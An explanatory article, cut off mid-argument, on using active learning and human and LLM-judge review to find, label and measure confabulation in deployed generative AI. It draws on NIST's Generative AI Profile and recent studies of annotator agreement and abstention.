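# Using active learning to find and track confabulation in generative AI

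## What confabulation is and how active learning can find it

A generative AI model confabulates when it confidently presents false, unsupported or self-contradictory content. This is more commonly called hallucination. For example, a chatbot might cite a court ruling that does not exist, or summarise a lease and give the notice period as 30 days when it is 60. Such errors are hard to spot because a confabulated sentence usually reads just like a correct one.

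Organisations that run generative models therefore need people to check outputs, but people can check very few of them. In active learning, a program uses the reviewers' verdicts so far to choose which outputs they should check next, in the hope that each new batch will be more useful than a random one. Machine-learning researchers developed the method mainly to train classifiers with fewer labelled examples, and it needs some adapting to search for errors.

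### What counts as confabulation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines confabulation broadly in its July 2024 Generative AI Profile, which is meant to help organisations apply NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* to generative systems. Under this definition, a system confabulates when it generates and confidently presents erroneous or false content. The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model generated earlier in the same context.

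These additions change what a reviewer has to look at. To catch a false statement about the world, the reviewer needs an outside source of truth. To catch a departure from the input, the reviewer compares the output with the document or instruction the user supplied. Even a true sentence can count as a departure, as when a summary of a patient's notes adds a correct fact about the illness that isn't in the notes. To catch a contradiction, the reviewer needs only the transcript. If an assistant says a warranty lasts two years and four messages later says it lasts three, at least one figure is wrong, and the reviewer can record a confabulation without finding out which.

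NIST treats confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment to approximate the statistical distribution of its training data, which can produce true or false sentences. (Training and grading that reward guessing over admitting ignorance make the problem worse.) The profile highlights the risk in open-ended prompts that call for long answers, and in fields where a good answer takes expertise or a lot of context. It also warns that confabulated reasoning and citations can lead readers to trust a wrong answer. Confabulation is mostly a problem in text, since people often want images, audio and video to be invented.

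Researchers often define confabulation more narrowly, though in different ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. By this definition, a model confabulates if it gives three different birth years for the same person on three attempts, but not if it gives the same wrong year every time, perhaps because its training data contained the mistake.

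Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the term in nearly the opposite way, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. They repeat the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", on the grounds that the model had access to the fact but applied it inconsistently. They reserve "confabulation" for errors that no version corrects, provided the model never expresses uncertainty in any of them. The label depends partly on how many versions are tried, since one more rephrasing could always produce a correct answer. In their experiments, the labels stabilized at about ten paraphrases.

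| What the model does when asked repeatedly | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on some attempts, right on others | Confabulation | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Wrong every time, with a different answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Wrong every time, with the same answer | Confabulation | Not confabulation | Confabulation |
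| Declines to answer every time | Not confabulation | Not confabulation | Not confabulation |

The last row follows from the requirement of confidence. An answer such as "I don't know" may disappoint users, but it warns them that the model is uncertain. Published work often doesn't make this distinction. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. A hallucination rate from this literature is therefore hard to interpret without checking what the researchers counted.

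The broad definition is the practical one for monitoring a deployed system, because a customer who acts on a false answer is harmed equally whether or not the model would have repeated it. The narrower definitions matter more for detection. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers to one question differ in meaning, can detect arbitrary errors but gives little sign of a mistake that the model repeats consistently.

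### What NIST recommends

The profile recommends active learning in a single sentence, action MG-4.1-004: "Implement active learning techniques to identify instances where the model fails ..." "MG-4.1" refers to the part of the framework's "Manage" function that covers monitoring after deployment. The profile tags each action with the risks it addresses, and this one's only tag is confabulation.

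The action does not prescribe a method, so an organisation must decide for itself what counts as a failure, how to choose outputs for review, how many to review and what to do with the results. The action also does not define "unexpected outputs". The phrase most naturally means outputs that the system's builders did not foresee, and these need not be false. Suppose a customer persuades a company's billing assistant to give accurate advice on a tenancy dispute. The builders did not expect that and may want to know about it, but the answer contains no confabulation. Confabulations can also be expected, as when builders know from testing that their assistant occasionally invents an order number. Searches for confabulations and for unexpected outputs will therefore overlap, but they need different labels, because a reviewer who can only mark outputs as false would not flag the tenancy advice.

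Four other actions in the profile bear on the same work:

- MS-2.5-001 warns against extrapolating a system's performance from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. The profile's appendix makes a related point about professional licensing exams: a good score on a test designed for humans does not guarantee that the system is reliable in that field.
- MS-2.5-003 calls for the review and verification of sources and citations in outputs, both before deployment and during later monitoring. It gives reviewers a concrete thing to check.
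- MG-4.1-002 covers processes for monitoring after deployment, including the evaluation of whether those processes work, and names confabulation among the risks to watch for.
- MG-4.3-002 covers policies and procedures to record and track reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts.

The error log from MG-4.3-002 can supply the first labelled examples for active learning, although the profile does not state this use explicitly. These examples cover only errors that someone noticed and reported.

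All of this is voluntary, as is the parent framework, which is under revision. A notice on the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), still in place in August 2026, cites the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 as one source of the changes. That plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST will update its playbook of suggested actions, which includes the *Manage* chapter, once the framework is finished. In June 2026, the overview page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* listed the Generative AI Profile by its original release date, 26 July 2024, and did not mention a revision. No new text of the framework or the profile seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026.

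The instruction to remove references to misinformation could eventually be applied to the profile, which uses that word for false content that stems from confabulation. The sentence on active learning contains none of the terms listed for removal.

### The active-learning loop

Suppose an assistant gives a company's customers 100,000 answers a month, 2% of them (2,000) are confabulated, and staff have time to review 500. Assume for now that the reviewers always judge correctly. If they pick answers at random, they will find about 10 confabulations (500 × 0.02) and miss about 1,990. In roughly 19 months out of 20, they will find between 4 and 16.

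Random review is even worse at finding any particular kind of error. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 confabulations have a common cause, such as a gap in the returns policy that the assistant fills with invented terms. A random sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of including even one of them, so the company would more likely than not finish the month without learning of the problem.

No selection method can find more than 500 confabulations on this budget, a quarter of the total. The loop below is meant to raise the number found from 10 towards that limit.

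1. Assemble the pool, which is the set of logged or prepared inputs and outputs from which the program will choose. Here it holds the month's 100,000 answers, each with the customer's question and any documents the assistant consulted. Reviewers will never see an answer that the logs leave out.
2. Score the pool. A formula gives every unreviewed answer a number that reflects how useful it would be to review. This formula is the selection rule, or in the literature the acquisition function. It can draw on warning signals, which are scores that a program computes without a human label and that tend to run higher when an output is confabulated. It can also draw on a surrogate model, a cheap model that predicts how likely the assistant is to have failed on each answer.
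3. Select a batch, say 50 answers. The program may take the 50 highest scores, or it may draw lots with better odds for the higher scores.
4. Review the batch. People read each answer, check it and give it a label: confabulated or not, perhaps with a note on the kind of error.
5. Update. The program refits the surrogate model on all the labels gathered so far. If reviewers have just found several invented return deadlines, answers that resemble them will probably move up the ranking. A topic that looked suspicious and turned out to be sound moves down.
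6. Repeat from the second step until the reviews run out, which in this case takes ten rounds.

The fifth step makes the process active. A company could instead rank all 100,000 answers once by some warning signal and read the top 500. This is reasonable and may work much better than random review, but what reviewers learn from the first 50 answers doesn't affect which other 450 they read. If the signal is high for a harmless reason, such as customers asking many vague questions about one product, reviewers will keep reading answers about that product until the review ends.

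The first round is difficult because there are no labels to learn from. A random first batch of 50 contains one confabulation on average, and about 36% of the time it contains none, which leaves the surrogate model without an example of what it is supposed to predict. Warning signals and old error reports help at this stage. Later, a surrogate model trained on three confabulations, all about returns, will tend to select more answers about returns, and an unrelated problem with warranties can go unreviewed. Selection rules therefore usually need to include some variety.

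### Training, finding and measuring

The loop can serve three different aims, and the selection rule has to fit the one in hand.

Most introductions to active learning present it as a way to train a model. A tutorial from Keras, a software library for building neural networks, applies the loop to a classifier of written reviews. People label a new batch, the classifier trains on it, and the cycle repeats until the classifier reaches an acceptable score or meets a business target. The tutorial uses uncertainty sampling, a family of selection rules that favour items whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence, because labelling an item the model already classifies with near-certainty will rarely improve it much. In this setting, the model that guides the selection is also the model being improved. An audit of a generative assistant usually involves two separate models. The surrogate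 model guides the selection and learns from the labels, while the assistant stays unchanged.

Finding failures requires a different way of choosing which answers to review. Suppose the surrogate model estimates a 50% chance of confabulation for one answer and a 95% chance for another. Uncertainty sampling would select the first because its label is harder to predict. A team collecting confabulations for engineers to study and fix would rather read the second. The team also has some reason to read uncertain answers, but only to improve the surrogate model so that it finds more failures in later rounds.

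Measuring how common confabulation is requires a third kind of sample, because one chosen to find confabulations can greatly overstate the rate. Suppose the surrogate model has sorted the month's answers into 10,000 suspect ones, of which 1,100 are confabulated, and 90,000 ordinary ones, of which 900 are. A team that reviews 500 answers chosen at random from the suspect group will find about 55 confabulations, more than five times as many as it would find by sampling the whole pool at random. That helps engineers who need to repair the system. But 55 out of 500 is 11%, while the assistant's true confabulation rate is 2%. The difference is due to sampling bias, the distortion that comes from choosing items for their likelihood of failure.

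The suspect group also leaves out 900 confabulations, nearly half the total, which are scattered among answers that look fine. To estimate the rate, reviewers have to read some of those ordinary answers, even though about 99 in 100 contain no confabulation. A simple random sample of 500 answers from the whole pool works tolerably well. It will usually put the rate within about 1.2 percentage points of the true 2%, but it will give the engineers only about 10 examples. Better designs can take more answers from the suspect group, as long as every answer in the pool has a known chance of selection.

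When to stop also depends on the aim. Training can end when the classifier is good enough, and measurement when the margin of error is small enough for the decision at hand. A search for failures has no clear stopping point, because a run of batches with nothing new may mean that few kinds of failure remain, or only that the surrogate model is now directing the search to the wrong places.

Action MG-4.1-004 is about finding confabulation, and NIST's action on harmful bias, MS-2.11-002, suggests a way to measure it. That action suggests that organisations label a sample of a deployed system's traffic by hand to learn how common denigrating content is. The same procedure would work for confabulation, but the labelling would come out of the same 500 reviews.

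## How reviewers decide that an output is confabulated

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers always judge correctly. In practice, reviewers must identify what an answer claims, find evidence on each claim, and decide how serious a mismatch must be to count as confabulation. Competent reviewers can disagree at every step, and the program that selects the next batch learns from their decisions.

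### Reviewing one answer

Suppose a customer in the UK asks a retailer's assistant about returning headphones bought online. The assistant retrieves the company's returns policy and replies:

> You can return the headphones within 30 days of delivery for a full refund, which will reach your card within 5 working days. UK law also gives you 14 days after delivery to cancel most online purchases, as the court confirmed in Harlow v Brightside Audio (case 4471 of 2019). Most customers who return this pair prefer the newer model. Sorry they weren't right for you!

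The reviewer, or a program run beforehand, splits the output into claims that someone could check separately. The opening sentence contains two claims, one about the return period and one about the refund time. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "which will reach your card" becomes "the refund will reach the customer's card". The reviewer then looks for evidence on each claim and labels it.

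| Claim | What the reviewer finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return the headphones within 30 days of delivery for a full refund | The policy gives the same terms | Supported |
| The refund will reach the customer's card within 5 working days | The policy gives 10 working days | Contradicted |
| UK law gives customers 14 days after delivery to cancel most online purchases | The policy is silent, but government guidance confirms it | Supported |
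| A court confirmed this in Harlow v Brightside Audio | No database lists the case, and its number belongs to a shipping dispute | Contradicted |
| Most customers who return this pair prefer the newer model | The company keeps no record of this | Unverifiable |
| Sorry they weren't right for you | Nothing to check | Not a factual claim |

The reviewer needs to take the most care with the citation. No source will state that an invented case does not exist, and a failed search usually justifies only "unverifiable", because many real judgments are hard to find. Here the reviewer can tell from the case number that the case is invented. If it were real, the reviewer would still need to read it, because an output can cite a real case for a point the court never made.

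The last step is to combine the labels. Under the simplest rule, one contradicted claim makes the whole answer confabulated, and this answer has two. The team must also decide in advance how to treat unverifiable claims. A strict team would flag an answer whose only fault was the remark about the newer model, because the assistant stated it as fact without support. If the team needs only a verdict on the whole answer, the reviewer can stop after checking the refund time and save several minutes, but then nobody will record the invented court case.

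In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) studied 170 answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. A language model split the answers into 1,913 claims, about 11 per answer, and three professional annotators checked each one. The final labels were 49% supported, 13% refuted, 29% lacking enough evidence either way, and 9% impossible to evaluate, such as opinions. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, so the annotators also recorded how central each claim was. They judged truth as of a stated date because 46% of the questions had answers that could change.

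The rule for merging three reviewers' labels is worth copying with some care. A reviewer who found evidence outranked any number who had found none, and a majority vote settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted". This rule and a similar one for opinions resolved 98% of the claims without discussion. Giving priority to the reviewer who found evidence makes sense because failing to find a page is weak evidence that no such page exists. But a final label can then rest on one reviewer's reading of one page, even if the other two found nothing decisive.

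### False, or only unsupported

The claim that the customer has a 14-day legal right is true but appears nowhere in the returns policy, so a reviewer will flag it only if the policy is the standard for judging the output. A claim can also match the retrieved document and still be false, as the claim about 30 days would be if the assistant had retrieved last year's policy and the company now allowed 60.

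*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standards. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific, checkable and false. Both standards pass a correct answer with nothing added, and both fail a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail attached. A correct answer that includes a true detail missing from the reference fails under reference faithfulness but passes under factual correctness.

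The standard depends on what the user asked for. A summary has to be faithful to its source, while an answer to a general question has to be true, whatever source the evidence comes from. Answers drawn from company documents arguably have to be both, in which case reviewers should record a separate label for each standard, because the repairs differ. Engineers can fix an outdated policy file in minutes, but it is harder to stop an assistant from adding made-up details to what accurate files say.

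### What reviewers need

Reviewers who don't know the subject can miss errors even when they have written definitions to check against. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which a value had the wrong digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply a definition, such as which emissions belong in which category, although the definitions appeared on every screen.

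Reviewers also need to work from the same sources. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that, before a 2025 competition on marking hallucinated passages, one team relabelled some of the official data by hand. Its labels had an average overlap of only 0.43 with the organisers' labels, where 1 would mean marking exactly the same text. The team's automated system reached 0.57. The team suspected that it had lacked the organisers' reference documents and had followed different guidelines. Niwa and colleagues avoided differences in sources by giving all three annotators the same saved web pages from an approved list of 1,397 domains, mostly those of public bodies, companies and news organisations. They excluded two fact-checking sites that might have given annotators a ready-made verdict. They also excluded PDFs to save time, which may explain some of the claims that nobody could settle.

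Written rules matter most for borderline cases, commonly hedged answers. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators counted a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but recorded a wrong answer as an ordinary error if the model signalled doubt. NIST's definition also requires confidence. Other rules should say how to treat partly supported claims and which date applies. Training helps people apply the rules consistently. The annotators for *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual collection of hallucinations, attended a structured session and received a protocol with examples for each task before they began.

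A second reader is valuable because confabulation is rare, which can make false alarms a large share of the flagged answers. Suppose a random batch of 500 answers contains 10 confabulations. A reviewer who catches all 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the 490 sound answers will produce about 10 false alarms, so about half of the flagged answers will be sound. Rereading the 20 or so flagged answers takes a colleague little time and should remove most of the false alarms. To learn about confabulations that the first reviewer missed, the colleague must also reread a random sample of the answers marked as sound. When the two readers cannot agree, someone needs the authority to decide, usually a more senior third person.

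### How often reviewers agree

The share of items that two reviewers label the same way measures their agreement, but it can be high by chance. If almost every answer is sound, two reviewers who flag a few at random will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

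Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 answers from a suspect part of the pool:

| | B: confabulated | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: confabulated** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **A: sound** | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 92 of the 100 answers. Each flags 10%, so by chance they would both flag 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. This lower figure better reflects how much they disagree about which answers are confabulated, since both flagged only six of the 14 answers that at least one of them flagged.

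Kappa depends heavily on how common confabulation is in the batch. If each reviewer had flagged half of the answers and they had still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Active learning changes the mix of answers, so a kappa from a batch full of suspect answers is not comparable with one from a random sample. Annotators for *MARCH* (2025), a set of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, agreed 98.9% of the time on one quality check but had a kappa of −0.006. They had given almost every item the same label, so they would have agreed about as often by chance. It is sensible to publish the full table next to the kappa.

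In recent studies, reviewers have agreed most when they started with the correct answer. The two annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* had verified answers and supporting evidence, and their kappas ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across 17 models. For *Halluverse-M^3*, annotators compared an original text with a version containing deliberately inserted errors, and the average was 0.83. Two annotators working for Valjakka and colleagues reached 0.81 on short factual answers, with reference answers supplied and outside searches allowed. Practice may also help. In *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled 143 AI-written comments on computer code in three rounds. They resolved their conflicts after each round, with a third person breaking ties, and kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.81 to 0.84.

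Reviewers agree less on harder material, even when they are experts. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors compared AI-written medical conclusions with published evidence reviews, fact by fact. After several rounds of work on the guidelines, their kappa was 0.52 for whether the review supported the AI's facts and 0.66 for whether the AI had covered the review's facts. Agreeing on the exact words at fault is harder still. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) reports that in one set of AI-written image descriptions, 80–86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of three annotators.

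Some high rates of agreement between annotators come from a task easier than the original one. When two extra annotators relabelled 50 claims for Niwa and colleagues, all the labels matched on 94% of them. But the extra annotators received the passage on which each original label was based, so the check didn't test whether they would have found the same evidence themselves.

Careful review is also slow and expensive. The doctors reported spending about six minutes on each fact. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators. At 11 claims per answer, that is around $85 an answer, so reviewing 500 answers this way would cost over $42,000. Untrained reviewers are quicker but less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They checked about 25 sentences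 an hour, and their individual verdicts matched labels from higher-quality raters 75% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 81%.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

If one reviewer misreads "10 working days" as 5, showing both reviewers the line in the policy settles the dispute. Other disputes can't be settled with more evidence. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she can return opened headphones, and the policy accepts goods "in resaleable condition". Two reviewers can both read the policy correctly and still disagree about whether opened headphones qualify. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) calls plausible differences like this human label variation and distinguishes them from annotation error.

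Reviewers can disagree even on questions of fact. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of labelled claims, reports that a neutral option between "correct" and "incorrect" caused most of the disagreements, so the final set uses only two labels. In image descriptions, annotators differed over where an error ended. When a model misidentified an object but described its appearance accurately, some marked the accurate description as an error too.

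Asking reviewers for their evidence and reasons helps distinguish labeling errors from real ambiguity. Gruber and colleagues describe a method in which annotators explain their labels and then judge, in a second round, whether the explanations are valid. A label whose explanation fails is probably an error, while conflicting labels with valid explanations suggest real ambiguity. Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that a label is correct, though. Most participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed the errors of definition, and they would have agreed with one another.

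These problems harm a learning loop in different ways if it treats every label as true. Scattered mistakes mainly slow it down, although the way it selects items may increase their number. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) points out that labellers typically make more mistakes on the items a model is most uncertain about. It proposes sending these items to the most reliable labellers and limiting the expected error in each batch.

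Labeling errors can do only modest damage to active learning. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) simulated a simple classifier that chose its own training examples from three numerical datasets while up to 30% of the labels were wrong. With correct labels, choosing the most uncertain examples beat random choice by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On one dataset, concentrating the errors on hard cases reduced this lead by about one point more than scattering them did, at most of the error rates tested. It had no clear extra effect on the other two. On average, the lead never disappeared. These results are mildly reassuring, but training a classifier on tidy measurements is a different task from searching prose for confabulations.

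Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than inconsistent ones. If reviewers flag every true statement that the policy omits, such as legal background, the surrogate model will learn that legal background predicts confabulation. It will then send them more answers with legal background, they will flag those too, and the extra labels will strengthen the error.

If reviewers would split evenly over the opened headphones, the best possible prediction for that answer is 50%, and more labels won't change that. Uncertainty sampling can therefore keep selecting ambiguous answers like this one without improving the predictions. Gruber and colleagues conclude that ordinary uncertainty sampling is unsuitable where people legitimately differ. They suggest collecting several labels for some items and keeping the split as the label. They also describe a selection rule that predicts how much reviewers will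 disagree and picks the items where the model's uncertainty differs most from that prediction. In this case, a company can solve the problem more cheaply by rewriting the policy to specify whether opened headphones count.

### Sharing the work with an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can label claims directly or give scores that help rank the pool, for a tiny fraction of what people cost. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report that the simplest version of their judge cost $0.009 per code comment with Google's Gemini 3. It reached an F1 of 0.82. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's flags that were right with the share of hallucinated comments it caught. Instructing the judge to argue both for and against each comment raised F1 to 0.85 and cost about half a cent more.

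An AI judge needs to be checked against human judgments before anyone relies on it. The medical study did this well. A third doctor settled the first two doctors' disagreements, which produced agreed labels for 129 facts in the AI-written conclusions. The researchers then tested several models and prompts on these facts, excluding any they had used as examples in a prompt. The best judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had an average F1 of 0.84 across the three labels. It also passed the Alternative Annotator Test, which leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks, roughly, whether the judge matches the remaining annotators as well as that person did.

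This result is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the two doctors agreed only moderately and matching them as well as they match each other is a low standard. Only 19 of the 129 facts contradicted the published review, so the test also provides little evidence about the errors most likely to hurt a patient. A team adapting this method would benefit from adding enough confabulated examples to the human-labelled set to measure how many the judge misses.

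A judge can also apply the wrong standard. Valjakka and colleagues had seven judges grade 900 short answers and compared the grades with human labels for factual correctness. When the prompt asked for faithfulness to the reference answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from one model, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. Telling it not to penalise true additions cut the false alarms to 40 and raised kappa to 0.62, but led it to miss 17 errors. Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed between the two prompts, so a judge's strength doesn't predict how it will interpret a vague instruction. One small model, Llama-3-8B, was too lenient and missed 117 of the 153 wrong answers.

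The context given to a judge model can matter as much as the prompt. Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim and the passage that settled it. When they added the original question and the full answer, four small open models became far more lenient. One labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, as if the answer were evidence for its own claims. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details, so an average score can overstate how well a judge handles the direct answers.

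Human labels are not always better than automated ones. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a judge with access to search and other tools matched the correct labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. When a judge and people still disagree, the cases may be borderline. *Peerify* (2026) reports that automated labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims from scientific peer reviews, and that the differences were mainly about what counted as partial support. But errors that are harmless when sorting outputs for review can still distort a measured confabulation rate. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automated evaluators may overcount or undercount a given system's errors. It recommends testing them separately on each system's outputs and on claims that require reading a long document.

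One way to share the work is to accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is high and send the rest to people. Jain and colleagues ran their judge 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. The judge alone was right on 87.7% of sentences. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of human reviewers. Sending those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

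Adding human review to an AI judge brings only a small gain, which depends on the judge's confidence being lower when it is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar schemes on questions from eight sources and gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them. In active learning, if people read only the outputs on which the judge has low confidence, they will never see the confabulations it passes with high confidence.

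### Should reviewers see the machine's verdict?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It adds that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Jain and colleagues tested how seeing different parts of the judge's work affected reviewers on the sentences the judge found hardest. Reviewers who saw its reasoning and verdict were correct about 85% of the time when the judge was right, compared with 71% without help. When the judge was wrong, they did significantly worse than reviewers working alone, so the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked better, raising accuracy to 79% when the judge was right without lowering it when the judge was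 wrong. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. People who saw a model's two most likely answers improved by 17 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong.

The design of the form can also bias the labels. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion. Those participants accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A review form that requires a written explanation for "confabulated" but only a click for "sound" encourages the same behaviour, and asking for evidence with either label would even out the effort. In the study, a bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

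These experiments tested verdicts rather than the scores that a selection rule assigns, but a score of "95% likely to be confabulated" is close to a verdict. There is still a reasonable case for showing reviewers the score. They can spend longer on the answers that seem most dangerous, and if the score comes with the claim that triggered it, they can check that claim first. This can save considerable time when there are 11 claims to check and each takes several minutes.

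The case against showing reviewers the model's score is stronger in an active-learning loop, because the reviewer's label is used to train the model that produced the score. If reviewers defer to a high score, the surrogate model trains on its own guesses, and the labels can no longer be used to detect that the guesses were wrong. Low scores also do harm, because they encourage reviewers to skim the answers in which unexpected confabulations occur. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of reviewers after they had had more practice, showing evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing the judge's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse than giving no help.

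On this evidence, reviewers should record a label before they see the score. They can have the retrieved documents and relevant quotations from the start. If they change their minds after seeing the score, the new label should be saved separately. Hiding the score isn't quite enough if every answer in the batch was chosen because it looked suspicious, as reviewers will soon work that out. Mixing in randomly chosen answers makes it harder for them to guess which ones were chosen as suspicious. A team that would rather test its own reviewers can show the score on a random half of a batch and compare how often the label agrees with the score in each half.

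## Turning judgements into a confabulation rate

Once reviewers have labelled a batch of outputs, the team can calculate several different confabulation rates from the same labels. Suppose customers ask an assistant 100 questions. It declines 20 and answers the other 80, with ten factual claims in each answer. Reviewers find 24 confabulated claims, spread over 16 answers. In 12 of those answers the errors are trivial, and in four they could cost the customer money. The team decides that an answer with costly errors is ten times as bad as one with trivial errors.

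| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | 24 ÷ 800 | 3% |
| Per answer, counting refusals as answers | 16 ÷ 100 | 16% |
| Per attempted answer | 16 ÷ 80 | 20% |
| Weighted by harm | (12 × 1 + 4 × 10) ÷ 100 | 0.52 points per question |

A customer about to act on an answer cares most about the 20%. Weighting the errors can reverse the ranking of two versions of the assistant. A version that made 20 trivial errors and no serious ones would have a worse rate per question than this one but a harm score of only 0.2. The weights are a matter of opinion, so it makes sense to publish the raw counts too.

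The rate per answer also depends on length. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 11 claims has about a 20% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98¹¹). An assistant can lower its rate per claim, however, by padding its answers with safe statements. Some tests report both rates. For Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) gives one rate per description and another per object mentioned. The test covers only 80 kinds of object, so inventing an object of any other kind doesn't affect either rate.

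### When a system declines to answer

Refusals can decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose both receive the same 100 questions, each with one correct answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 54 |
| Wrong | 30 | 6 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 70% | 54% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 6% |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 30% | 10% |

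System A gives more correct answers, but system B makes a fifth as many errors, and a larger share of its answers are correct. The two systems may even contain the same knowledge, since B's totals would match A's exactly if it had guessed on its 40 abstentions and got 16 right.

Two of OpenAI's models differ in a similar way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports their results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. o4-mini got 24% of all questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it abstained on 52%. Counting only the questions each model attempted, the error rates were about 76% and 54%. The post does not specify whether the models could search the web.

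A "hallucination rate" can also be the share of wrong answers among the questions a system did not get right. By this measure, A's rate is 100% (30 of 30) and B's is 13% (6 of 46). This probably explains why the website Live in the Future reports both 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of nearly 90% for GPT-5.5 on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test in April 2026. The two figures can't both be shares of all questions. If the hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, the model gave wrong answers to a little under 40% of all questions. It is unclear whether the model had web search, and a secondary account is weak evidence for the scores themselves.

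Even the number of abstentions depends on the counting method. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) counted them both with an AI grader, which judged the content of each reply, and with a simple program, which looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one open model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. A team therefore needs a written rule for replies that discuss a question at length without committing to an answer.

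### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, and on that measure A beats B. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that reporting only accuracy is one reason confabulation persists. Their argument has two parts, one about how models first learn and one about how developers grade them.

The first part concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine testing the model as a judge on an equal mix of true statements and random errors, and they prove a lower bound on how often it will write errors:

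error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both corrections are often small. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, for example, and pretraining tends to keep δ low.

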